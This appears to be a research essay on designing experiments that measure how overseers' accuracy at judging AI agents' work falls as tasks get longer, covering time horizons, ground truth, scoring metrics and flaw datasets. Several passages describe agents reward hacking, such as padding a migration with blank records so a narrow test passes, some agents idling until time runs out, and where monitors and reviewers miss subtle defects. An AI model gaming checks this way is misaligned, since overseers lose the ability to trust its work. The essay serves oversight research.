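# Measuring how oversight accuracy changes as AI tasks get longer: experimental designs

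## What an oversight accuracy curve measures

An oversight accuracy curve shows how often a reviewer correctly judges an AI system's work as a function of how long the same work would take a skilled person. These curves have become useful because AI systems now produce work that would take a programmer a full day, and the reviewer who has to approve it rarely has a day to check it.

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that moves customer records from an old database to a new one, a task that would take a competent programmer about eight hours. The system finishes in forty minutes and returns a few thousand lines of code, a summary and a set of passing tests. A reviewer then has thirty minutes to decide whether the program is correct. One line drops every record that lacks a postcode. No test includes such a record, and the line looks like ordinary data cleaning, so the reviewer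 can easily miss the error and approve the program.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes nearly the same situation and notes that even when tests pass and the list of changes is compact, it may be unclear whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to agents doing more on long tasks than a person can follow, and to the evidence about any one choice being spread over messages, tool results and intermediate files.

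The agent is the AI system that does the work. The overseer judges the work, and can be a person, another AI system, or a combination of them. The oversight scheme is the full procedure the overseer uses to reach a verdict, including any AI help. Ground truth is the correct verdict, which the experimenter knows but the overseer does not. For the database program, the ground truth is "faulty".

### Why developers need the verdicts

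Developers use verdicts on an agent's work in two places. The first is training, where they reward outputs that get good marks and the model learns to produce more of them. If the overseer approves a database program that quietly drops awkward records, training rewards the agent for dropping them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this kind of failure, in which a system exploits flaws in what its designers specified, as one of two sources of misalignment.

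People still do most of the checking before an agent's work is used. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. But *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports experiments in which people who seemed engaged with an agent's work still missed defects that produced no visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when they came straight after a task that had visibly gone wrong, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The counts are small, but they suggest that alertness fades quickly after a visible failure.

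Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, is an attempt to fix this by giving the overseer AI help, so that their judgement stays accurate on harder work. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The word "amplified" has an older source in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which defines an "amplification operator" as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model. In the database case, the help might be a second AI system that searches the code for places where records disappear, or two systems that argue to the reviewer for and against approval.

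The Google DeepMind paper sets a demanding standard, under which oversight would be sufficient if the overseer knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced its output and always endorsed outputs correctly. To approach this in practice, the paper proposes using the AI system itself to show the overseer the reasons behind that output.

Helping overseers does not always make them more accurate. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Every form of AI assistance tested in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) made raters slower. Because speed, confidence and accuracy can change independently, developers have to measure accuracy directly to know whether a scheme works.

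### The curve and the horizon

Write T for task length, meaning the time a skilled person with little prior context would need. For a given agent, oversight scheme and review budget (the time, tools and access the overseer may use on one item), the accuracy curve is

A(t) = P(the verdict matches the ground truth | T = t).

The oversight horizon is the task length at which A(t) falls to a stated level. The term is adapted from the "time horizon" that researchers use for agents and is not yet standard. In a hypothetical example, if reviewers are right on 95% of half-hour tasks, 90% of two-hour tasks, 80% of eight-hour tasks and 65% of thirty-two-hour tasks, their 80% oversight horizon is eight hours. Useful AI help for reviewers would lengthen that horizon.

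Accuracy can fall as tasks get longer even if the overseer's ability to judge the work stays the same. For example, if an overseer approves everything and the agent succeeds on 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, the overseer's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. An accuracy curve is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports the agent's success rate at each length.

### Five quantities that people confuse

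"Long task" can mean several things, and the table applies five of these meanings to the database program. Its figures are made up for illustration, except for the eight hours, the forty minutes and the thirty minutes.

| Quantity | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Time a skilled, low-context person needs to do the work | 8 hours |
| Running time | Time the agent takes | 40 minutes |
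| Transcript size | Amount of text and number of actions in the agent's record | 300,000 tokens (word fragments) |
| Review time | Time the overseer spends on the verdict | 30 minutes |
| Agent's time horizon | Task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate | 12 hours, at 50% |

Task length is the time a person takes to do the work, so it depends on whom the experimenter times. The evaluation nonprofit METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mostly times skilled contractors who have never seen the project, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Someone who already knows the code would be quicker. METR also requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule matters for oversight too, because a thousand reviewers could divide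 those problems among themselves but could not so easily divide the job of judging a system in which each fix depends on the last. Task length is also different from difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty.

Running time is usually far shorter than task length. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. A long run may also contain little work. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to keep working for a set period, and some runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to finish early and then sleep until the time was up.

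Transcript size determines how much an overseer could read, but not how much of it matters. For example, an agent that retries a failing command fifty times produces a long transcript even if the task is easy. According to *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of long computer-use runs, part of the judge's work is to decide which parts of the history are relevant to success.

Some of the best figures on review time come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. On 220 of its tasks, experts reported needing 404 minutes on average to do the work, while graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's version, or about 27% as long. At that ratio, an eight-hour program would need about 130 minutes of review, more than four times what the reviewer in the example has. The ratio is an average over many kinds of work,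 so it may not hold for code. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that, as a result of this review time, an expert who reviews every output can work at most about 3.7 times faster than before, even if the model answers instantly. It also criticizes the GDPval analysis for assuming perfect review, when any review of finite length misses something.

An agent's time horizon summarizes its performance across many tasks and doesn't directly measure whether a particular piece of work is correct. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Before looking at the work, an overseer who knows only that a task is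 near the agent's horizon can predict whether the agent succeeded little better than chance.

### Doing and checking

Checking an answer doesn't necessarily get harder as finding it gets harder. Anthropic reports that its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a formal proof language. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof, however long the agent worked, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. By contrast, to check a security audit that reports no vulnerabilities, an overseer has to search for vulnerabilities and may spend about as long as the auditor did.

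Most software lies between these cases. Tests run automatically, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. Sun and colleagues made altered programs that pass every existing test but depart from their documentation, much as the postcode line might.

The two abilities also improve for different reasons. Developers can most easily train agents on work that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest evaluation results, which include tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary of press coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker on these tasks than on coding and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is close to what an overseer does. If that pattern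 holds more widely, agents will get better at long coding jobs faster than AI overseers get better at judging work that has no automatic test.

Human overseers face a simpler limit, which is their time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the hours each one needs, and C is the hours reviewers have. Faster agents raise V, and longer tasks probably raise L. When an organisation exceeds this limit, its reviews get shallower. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely on average to be valid.

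*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models the difference in rates by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Each player's skill at the game rises with general ability, but only within a certain range. Below that range the player is too weak to play, and above it extra ability no longer helps. An improvement that both players share can therefore widen the gap in skill in one game and leave it unchanged in another. The paper also considers a chain in which trusted models oversee stronger models, which then oversee even stronger ones. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in a debate game and 9.4% in a war game.

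Agents that do the work about equally well can differ in how much checking they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. One needed human review on 39.2% of its work and the other on 29.6% to reach the same 76% reliability.

### Where the truth comes from

An experimenter can compute accuracy only where she knows the correct verdict, which is hardest to establish on the longest tasks. Even after METR enlarged its task suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for the long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. She gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

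Those numbers concern the horizontal axis, but the verdict is also uncertain. GDPval's tasks average about seven hours of expert work, and its human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. When an overseer disagrees with a grader, either may be wrong. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes more broadly that people in real workplaces might not agree on whether someone did a job well, even after it is finished.

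Experimenters can establish ground truth in three main ways. They can use task suites with automatic scoring, where hidden tests determine whether the agent succeeded. They can collect reference answers from experts who are stronger than both the overseer and the AI system, which is known as sandwiching. Or they can plant errors in work they believe to be sound and count how many the overseer catches.

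Few published studies plot oversight accuracy against human task length. This is partly because few benchmarks report how long their tasks take a person, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) is an exception. It found no convincing trend with human time across six main tasks, though the capability gap between agent and monitor did help predict misses. The Engels paper also uses the capability gap as its variable. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* instead uses the length of the agent's written reasoning. The monitor's accuracy tended to rise with that length, presumably because longer reasoning gives a monitor more evidence. Longer tasks may well lower accuracy, so a study that substitutes transcript length for task length could get the direction of the trend wrong.

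## Building tasks of graded length with known answers

To plot oversight accuracy against task length, an experimenter needs finished work for which she knows both the task length and the correct verdict. She chooses a domain, writes tasks of many lengths, times skilled people on them, writes a scorer, runs agents and stores every attempt with its true outcome. The overseer then sees the attempt but not the scorer. METR's task suites, built to measure agents, are the best-documented example of most of these steps, although an oversight study has some extra requirements.

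### Choosing a domain and writing the tasks

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR researcher David Rein gives three reasons for this in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The AI risks that concern his colleagues depend on these skills, AI developers concentrate on them, and a program is far easier to check automatically than a piece of fiction. The last reason probably matters most for an oversight study, because the experimenter needs to score hundreds of attempts reliably.

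The domain also determines which task lengths are worth building. In a METR note (2026), one of the main researchers on its time-horizon work reports that agents' horizons are similar in maths and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. An agent that completes half of two-hour programming tasks might therefore complete only half of one-to-three-minute tasks that involve clicking through a website. A study of computer use would need many more short tasks than a study of programming.

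Each task's instructions and files should contain everything a newcomer needs. Otherwise an overseer may reject good work because she guessed differently from the scorer about what the client wanted. Tasks should also be written in families, so that the subject stays roughly constant while the length changes. For the customer-database job in the previous section, one family might consist of the same kind of migration with one, six and forty tables.

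An AI's results on tasks in the same family tend to be alike, so nine similar tasks provide less evidence than nine unrelated ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as three tasks.

Their suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections:

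- 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to work out the rules for converting a data file from examples.
- 7 machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours

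The collections cover different ranges of task length, and Kwa and colleagues found a jump in agents' success rates at about one minute, where the tasks switch from the first collection to the second. An oversight curve built from several collections could have a similar jump, and it would be hard to tell whether task length or the change of collection caused it. Where possible, each task family should span several length bands.

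### Timing people

The experimenter next decides whom to time. Rein's rule of thumb is to pick people who would normally do such work, since the time someone chosen at random would take to write a GPU program is uninformative. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

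When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors, who were unfamiliar with the project, took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Researchers studying oversight can use either scale but have to state which, especially if their overseers are maintainers who already know the code.

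If n people succeed, in times t₁ to tₙ, the task length is their geometric mean:

T = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose three programmers finish the migration in 4, 6 and 18 hours. The geometric mean is about 7.6 hours and the ordinary average is 9.3. Rein prefers the geometric mean because completion times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and one very slow person would dominate the ordinary average. The effect is modest. According to METR, using the ordinary average would raise task times by about 25%.

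Failed attempts are harder to use. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 on the single-step tasks. METR excludes the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But when someone gives up after ten hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, can use this evidence. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raised agents' time horizons by 28% to 47% but changed their doubling times by less than 10%. Excluding failures is a smaller problem for a study that mainly tests whether oversight accuracy falls with length than for one that reports an oversight horizon in hours.

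The main obstacle to timing people on long tasks is the amount of skilled work required. Ten 32-hour tasks with three successful attempts each would take 960 hours, and perhaps twice that if half of all attempts fail. All of TH1 used 2,529 hours. Experimenters therefore use estimates for long tasks, which can be biased. For SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks took contractors. Price is not an obvious substitute either, since OpenAI found no correlation between what a freelance programming job paid and a model's chance of completing it. The safest course is to label every task length as measured or estimated, and to check whether the accuracy curve changes when tasks with estimated lengths are left out.

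### Scoring attempts and preparing them for the overseer

A scorer is a program that takes the finished work and returns a pass, a fail or a number. If it returns a number, the experimenter needs a threshold for passing. HCAST uses the same target score that the human contractors were trying to reach. The threshold for RE-Bench is the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours.

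An overseer needs to know the threshold too. One eight-hour task in TH1 requires a program that runs 30 times faster, and an overseer who doesn't know that target can't reliably judge whether a 25-fold improvement is enough. The measured speedup is also worth recording, because approving a 29-fold improvement is a much smaller mistake than approving a program that gives wrong answers.

The experimenter then runs the agents. METR first tries a new model on a small development set to choose its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six independent times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on tokens and time. The process usually takes one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and runs have to restart.

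For each run, the experimenter should store the final files, the full transcript, the model, the scaffold, the limits and the raw score. The scaffold matters because it can change the outcome. When METR moved its evaluations from its own software to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, two of the five models it compared scored significantly lower.

The overseer receives the instructions and the finished work, plus the transcript if the oversight scheme includes it. The experimenter withholds the hidden tests, the score and any reviewers' notes. She should also search the transcript for the answer, because an agent that could run the scorer while working may have left its score there.

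### How METR ran short of long tasks

Agents improved faster than METR could lengthen its suite. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest, whereas it had measured times for six of the 14 long tasks in TH1.

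The new tasks also changed the results. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Oversight horizons could also depend on the choice of tasks, so two studies with different suites may disagree even if their overseers are equally good.

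Within months, TH1.1 was also too easy for the strongest agents. Lee explains that METR can bracket an agent's ability only if the suite contains both tasks that the agent solves and tasks that it fails. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. This limit also affects oversight studies, because an agent that solves nearly every long task leaves few natural errors for an overseer to catch.

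METR's next suite, TH2, followed on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of press coverage, the added tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. The summary gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, close to the 131 days from TH1.1, and reports only that some capabilities have kept growing exponentially since. Kinniment and colleagues' title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

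Estimated task lengths need particular care when most of the estimates are for long tasks. METR's note on limitations credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could distort how much progress appears to have accelerated. In an oversight study, if tasks labelled as 40 hours really take 20, a measured oversight horizon of 40 hours should be 20.

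### Long work and merely plentiful work

Under METR's rule about the thousand one-hour maths problems, an experimenter who is short of long tasks cannot make one by bundling short ones. METR also doesn't count a search for needles in a ten-million-word haystack as a long task, because many people could each search a part. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

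Bundling would also produce a misleading curve. If an agent solves each one-hour problem 99% of the time, independently, its chance of solving all thousand is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the bundle looks extremely hard even though no single problem is. The accuracy of an overseer who approves or rejects the whole bundle is similarly misleading, because it depends mainly on how many problems she has time to open.

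If ten skilled people who could not talk to each other would finish a task in about a tenth of the time one person would need, the experimenter should record the length of one part. Most real projects are only partly separable. A forty-table migration, for example, might contain thirty tables that people could convert separately and ten that depend on each other. The ten dependent tables are the better guide to the migration's length, and an overseer is also more likely to miss an error that arises from how they fit together.

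### Where the correct verdict comes from

The table compares hidden tests with four other ways to establish ground truth. The lengths are rough guides, since cost usually sets the limit.

| Source of truth | How the experimenter knows | How far it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | A program checks the finished work | Hours to days | Tests miss faults that nobody anticipated |
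| Truth by construction | She built the problem from its answer, or inserted the fault | Days or more, if the problem is cheap to build | Artificial problems may be unlike ordinary work |
| Expert judgement | Specialists review the work with ample time | As far as she can pay for the review | Experts disagree and overlook things |
| Later outcomes | She waits to see whether the work fails in use | No fixed limit | Slow, and some faults never surface |
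| Computer-checked proof | A proof checker verifies every step | Years of human work | Covers only claims that someone can state formally |

Building a task with a known answer can take surprisingly little work. In one RE-Bench task that Rein describes, the agent must repair a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it. Whoever scrambled it knows the right answer immediately, while machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do decently well. For the customer database, the experimenter could generate the old records herself and would then know exactly which ones the new database should contain.

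Some tasks that suit agents are poor tests of oversight. Another of METR's tasks is to find a collision in a modified hash function, meaning two different inputs that give the same output. Finding a collision is hard, but an overseer with a computer can quickly confirm one by hashing both inputs, so her accuracy would stay near 100% however long the search took. In a good oversight task, the experimenter knows something that the overseer can't easily work out, such as the contents of the hidden tests or the location of a planted error.

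Later outcomes are a convenient way to judge work that takes months, because the experimenter doesn't have to build anything. If customers complain after a data migration that their records have vanished, the migration was faulty. But a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that it was sound, because customers who don't log in won't notice missing records. People are also more likely to find faults in widely used work, because it gets more scrutiny.

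Computer-checked proofs probably provide the strongest ground truth for very long tasks. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, putting its proof into a form that a computer can check. This theorem lists the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The formalization exposed errors in the published arguments.

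An experimenter could treat the published papers as the attempts, the mathematicians who had accepted them as the overseers, and the checked version as ground truth that arrived years later. She would have to decide whether the overseers' verdict is about the result or the argument, because the theorem turned out to be true even though some of the arguments for it contained errors. She would also have to apply the rule on divisible work. Many mathematicians wrote the proof in parallel, so the length of a single connected argument is a better measure of task length than the total of 15,000 pages.

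A proof checker is better at confirming sound work than at identifying faulty work. If agents fail to formalize an argument, the argument may be wrong, or the agents may not have found a way to formalize it. The experimenter can label the argument faulty only once someone has located the error.

### When the scorer is wrong

A scorer can wrongly fail good work if the instructions are confusing or the test is too strict. It can also pass bad work if the test is too narrow, and an agent may find a way to satisfy the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In the migration task, the agent might discover that the test only counts records and add blank ones in place of those that are missing.

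These problems are common even in carefully built suites. Between TH1 and TH1.1, METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks and dropped 15 others, together nearly a third of the original 170. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to game.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may have been gamed. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to re-score. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish, since a run that hit its token limit is weak evidence of whether the agent could do the work.

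Oversight studies have a particular reason to re-score the agent's work before counting results, because scoring errors distort the measured accuracy of overseers. Suppose the agent pads the database with blank records and the scorer passes the work. Without re-scoring, the study would count a careful overseer's objection as a false alarm and a careless overseer's approval as correct.

Random label errors also pull measured accuracy towards 50%. If the overseer's true accuracy is A and a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of her verdicts, the experimenter observes

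A_observed = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e.

If an overseer judges 90% of tasks correctly, its measured accuracy will be about 89% when 1% of the labels are wrong and 82% when 10% are wrong. Longer tasks usually have more complicated scorers, so their labels may well be wrong more often. Measured accuracy would then fall with task length even if the overseer were equally accurate at every length.

The experimenter should re-examine the items where the overseer and the scorer disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. If both are usually right, the disagreements contain most of the label errors. But re-examining only the disagreements can only raise the overseer's measured accuracy, because every correction turns an apparent mistake by the overseer into a success. The people who re-examine the items should not know what the overseer decided.

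The checks used to flag runs can have blind spots. If language models do most of the flagging and the overseer is a similar model, both may miss the same tricks, and the study would overstate the overseer's accuracy. Humans therefore need to review at least some of the unflagged runs.

### Balancing sound and faulty attempts

Agents produce mostly sound work on short tasks and mostly faulty work on long ones. If an agent succeeds on 95% of half-hour tasks, the experimenter needs about 600 attempts to collect 30 faulty ones. With a weaker agent that fails half the time, she needs only about 60. But if weak agents supply all the short faulty work and strong agents supply all the long faulty work, she can't tell whether differences in the overseer's accuracy are due to task length or to the agent. A better design uses at least two agents in every length band, with some agents shared between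 neighbouring bands.

Adding more agents won't necessarily produce both successes and failures on every task. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, so models tend to fail the same tasks. Repeated runs can help, because when an agent succeeds on some of its six runs at a task and fails on the rest, the experimenter gets both sound and faulty attempts at that task. These pairs are especially useful because an overseer can't score well on them just by guessing which tasks are hard. But they shouldn't be the only items, because that would exclude every task the agent always fails.

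The kind of fault matters as well as the number. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and classed half of them as premature abandonment. An overseer needs little skill to reject a database migration that stops after three tables. If unfinished work makes up most of the faulty attempts in the longest band, the catch rate there will be much higher than it would be for finished work with a hidden defect. A simple fix is to report results separately for attempts that the agent presented as complete.

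A sensible default is to use roughly equal numbers of sound and faulty attempts in each band, so that the experimenter can estimate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate about equally well. Before discarding any surplus attempts, she should record how often the agent failed in the full set, because she needs that figure to work out how accurate the overseer would be at the agent's real failure rate.

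### Keeping tasks private

Developers can train models on tasks that a computer can mark, and METR notes that they train models extensively on this kind of work. If a task suite becomes public, later agents may do better on it than on other tasks of the same length. An AI overseer may also have seen the tasks, and could compare the attempt with a solution it remembers. Its accuracy would then be a poor measure of how well it judges unfamiliar work.

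METR requires outside companies that host open models to retain none of the data from its private tasks. An oversight study should apply the same rule to the overseer and to any AI assistant, since both receive the instructions and a full attempt. The scorer should run outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't read or change it. People who were timed on a task should not later judge attempts at it. The experimenter can still publish a few sample tasks along with the lengths, verdicts and analysis code, which is enough for others to check her calculations.

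## Choosing the score and the comparisons

Because agents fail more often on longer tasks, an oversight study needs scores that separate the overseer's skill from the agent's failure rate.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose an overseer flags 80% of faulty work and 10% of sound work at every task length. On short tasks, 90% of the agent's work is sound. Out of 1,000 attempts, she approves 810 of the 900 sound ones and flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones, so her accuracy is 89%. On long tasks, only 30% of the work is sound. Out of 1,000 attempts, she approves 270 of the 300 sound ones and flags 560 of the 700 faulty ones, so her accuracy is 83%.

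Her accuracy falls by only six points, but the work she approves gets much worse. She approves 830 short attempts, of which 97.6% are sound, and 410 long attempts, of which only 65.9% are. If a company relied on her approval, about one in 40 of the short programs it accepted would be faulty, compared with about one in three of the long ones.

Approving everything would score 90% on the short tasks and 30% on the long ones. The short-task score would be one percentage point higher than hers, even though approving everything catches no faults.

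If s is the share of work that is sound, C the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = s(1 − F) + (1 − s)C.

Accuracy can also rise with task length, because it moves from 1 − F towards C as s falls. An overseer with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would score 81% on the short tasks and 87% on the long ones. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that longer tasks are easier to oversee.

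### What each score measures

| Score | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (C) | Share of faulty work that the overseer flags | How much bad work does she stop? |
| False-alarm rate (F) | Share of sound work that she flags | How much good work does she hold up? |
| Balanced accuracy | (C + 1 − F) / 2 | How well do her verdicts separate sound from faulty work, whatever the mix? |
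| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Chance that she rates a random faulty item as more suspicious than a random sound one, with ties counting half | How well can she rank work, before anyone picks a cut-off for flagging it? |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes: of the items she calls 70% likely to be faulty, about 70% are | Can others take her confidence at face value? |

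The overseer in the first example has a balanced accuracy of 85% at both lengths. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this score for choosing AI judges. It shows that when a judge compares two models' failure rates, the difference it measures is the true difference multiplied by C − F. With the rates above, a true gap of 20 points between two agents would be measured as 14 points.

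Some researchers use macro-F1 instead. The F1 score for faulty work is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flagged items that are faulty. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for sound work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal chose it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) because plain accuracy rewards judges that default to one verdict. Their choice is reasonable when every oversight scheme faces the same items, as in their experiments. But Collot and colleagues point out that macro-F1 also depends on the mix of faulty and sound work. For the overseer above, it rises from 0.76 on short tasks to 0.81 on long ones, while her accuracy falls.

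Balanced accuracy makes a hidden assumption about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 83 of 1,000 items are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, but whether 16 more catches are worth 64 more false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In this set, balanced accuracy treats one miss as equal to about 11 false alarms. An experimenter should therefore always report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate alongside balanced accuracy.

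The two kinds of mistake also have different effects in training. Elasky and colleagues note that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false alarm only withholds a reward. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small language models as judges and reports that approvals of wrong answers made up about 60–65% of the three best judges' errors. That figure depends partly on how many answers were wrong, so the catch rate would be more informative.

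AUC is useful when overseers give a degree of suspicion and not just a verdict. Long work might make an overseer more suspicious of everything, which would raise both her catch rate and her false-alarm rate. If her AUC stays the same, she can still tell sound work from faulty work, and a different cut-off would restore the old balance between the two rates, but no cut-off will fully restore that balance if her AUC falls.

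Calibration is harder to maintain across task lengths. In the first example, a flag on short work is right 47% of the time and a flag on long work 95% of the time, so an overseer who is equally confident in every flag can't be calibrated at both lengths. If the experimenter has evened out the mix of sound and faulty work, she should tell the overseers. Otherwise, their stated probabilities may reflect the failure rate they expect from the agent.

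None of these scores directly measures whether an agent does better by being honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that current models are truthful often enough that trusting them would beat most schemes with weak judges. It proposes the agent score difference, which compares an agent's reward for arguing for the true answer with its reward for arguing for a false one. This score is more useful to someone who plans to train an agent on the verdicts.

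### Right verdict, wrong reason

An overseer might reject the customer-database program from the first section because its comments are untidy. Her verdict would count as correct even though she never noticed the missing records. There are three levels of success here:

- The right verdict: the program is faulty.
- The right location: she points to the line that drops records.
- The right reason: she explains that the line discards customers who have no postcode.

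Experimenters can ask a verifier to report whether a solution contains an error, where the error is, and why it is wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs an AI verifier to quote the wrong text and explain the error, or to return an empty list if the solution is correct. AgentProcessBench, a benchmark of agents' runs, goes further and scores individual steps.

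Scores can differ widely between levels. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 64 pairs of functions. In each pair, one function uses memory after releasing it and the other is a repaired version. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they identified the correct type of bug in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. About 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. In one example, a model correctly reports the bug but points to the wrong line because it relies on an out-of-date comment, so an engineer who followed its explanation would leave the real bug in place.

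Counting only complaints that give the right reason can lower the false-alarm rate more than the catch rate. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether AI judges detect that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given both standards, it complained about 38 of the 48 faulty answers and gave the right reason for 37. It also complained about 19 of 48 correct answers that cited the new standard, but none of those complaints was that the standard was out of date. Its false-alarm rate was 40% or zero, depending on whether unrelated complaints count. Experimenters should decide whether to count them before seeing the results.

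### The FindTheFlaws datasets

Few datasets record both whether a piece of work is wrong and what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) introduces five that do, all with long written solutions or arguments.

| Dataset | Work to judge | Source of the errors | Who checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 190 solutions, mainly in maths, science and finance | GPT-4 inserted them into experts' solutions | The researchers |
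| Adversarial MedQA | 222 answers to medical exam questions | GPT-4 made them while answering | Two clinicians per question, with the exam's answer key |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 382 solutions to graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted them, and experts revised most of them | 20 experts, 17 with PhDs |
| Python650 | 633 programs, with arguments for and against each | GPT-4 inserted bugs, and tests confirmed them | Two programmers per problem, and a lecturer for disputes |
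| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | GPT models made them while arguing for both answers to a question | Two or three specialists for every sentence |

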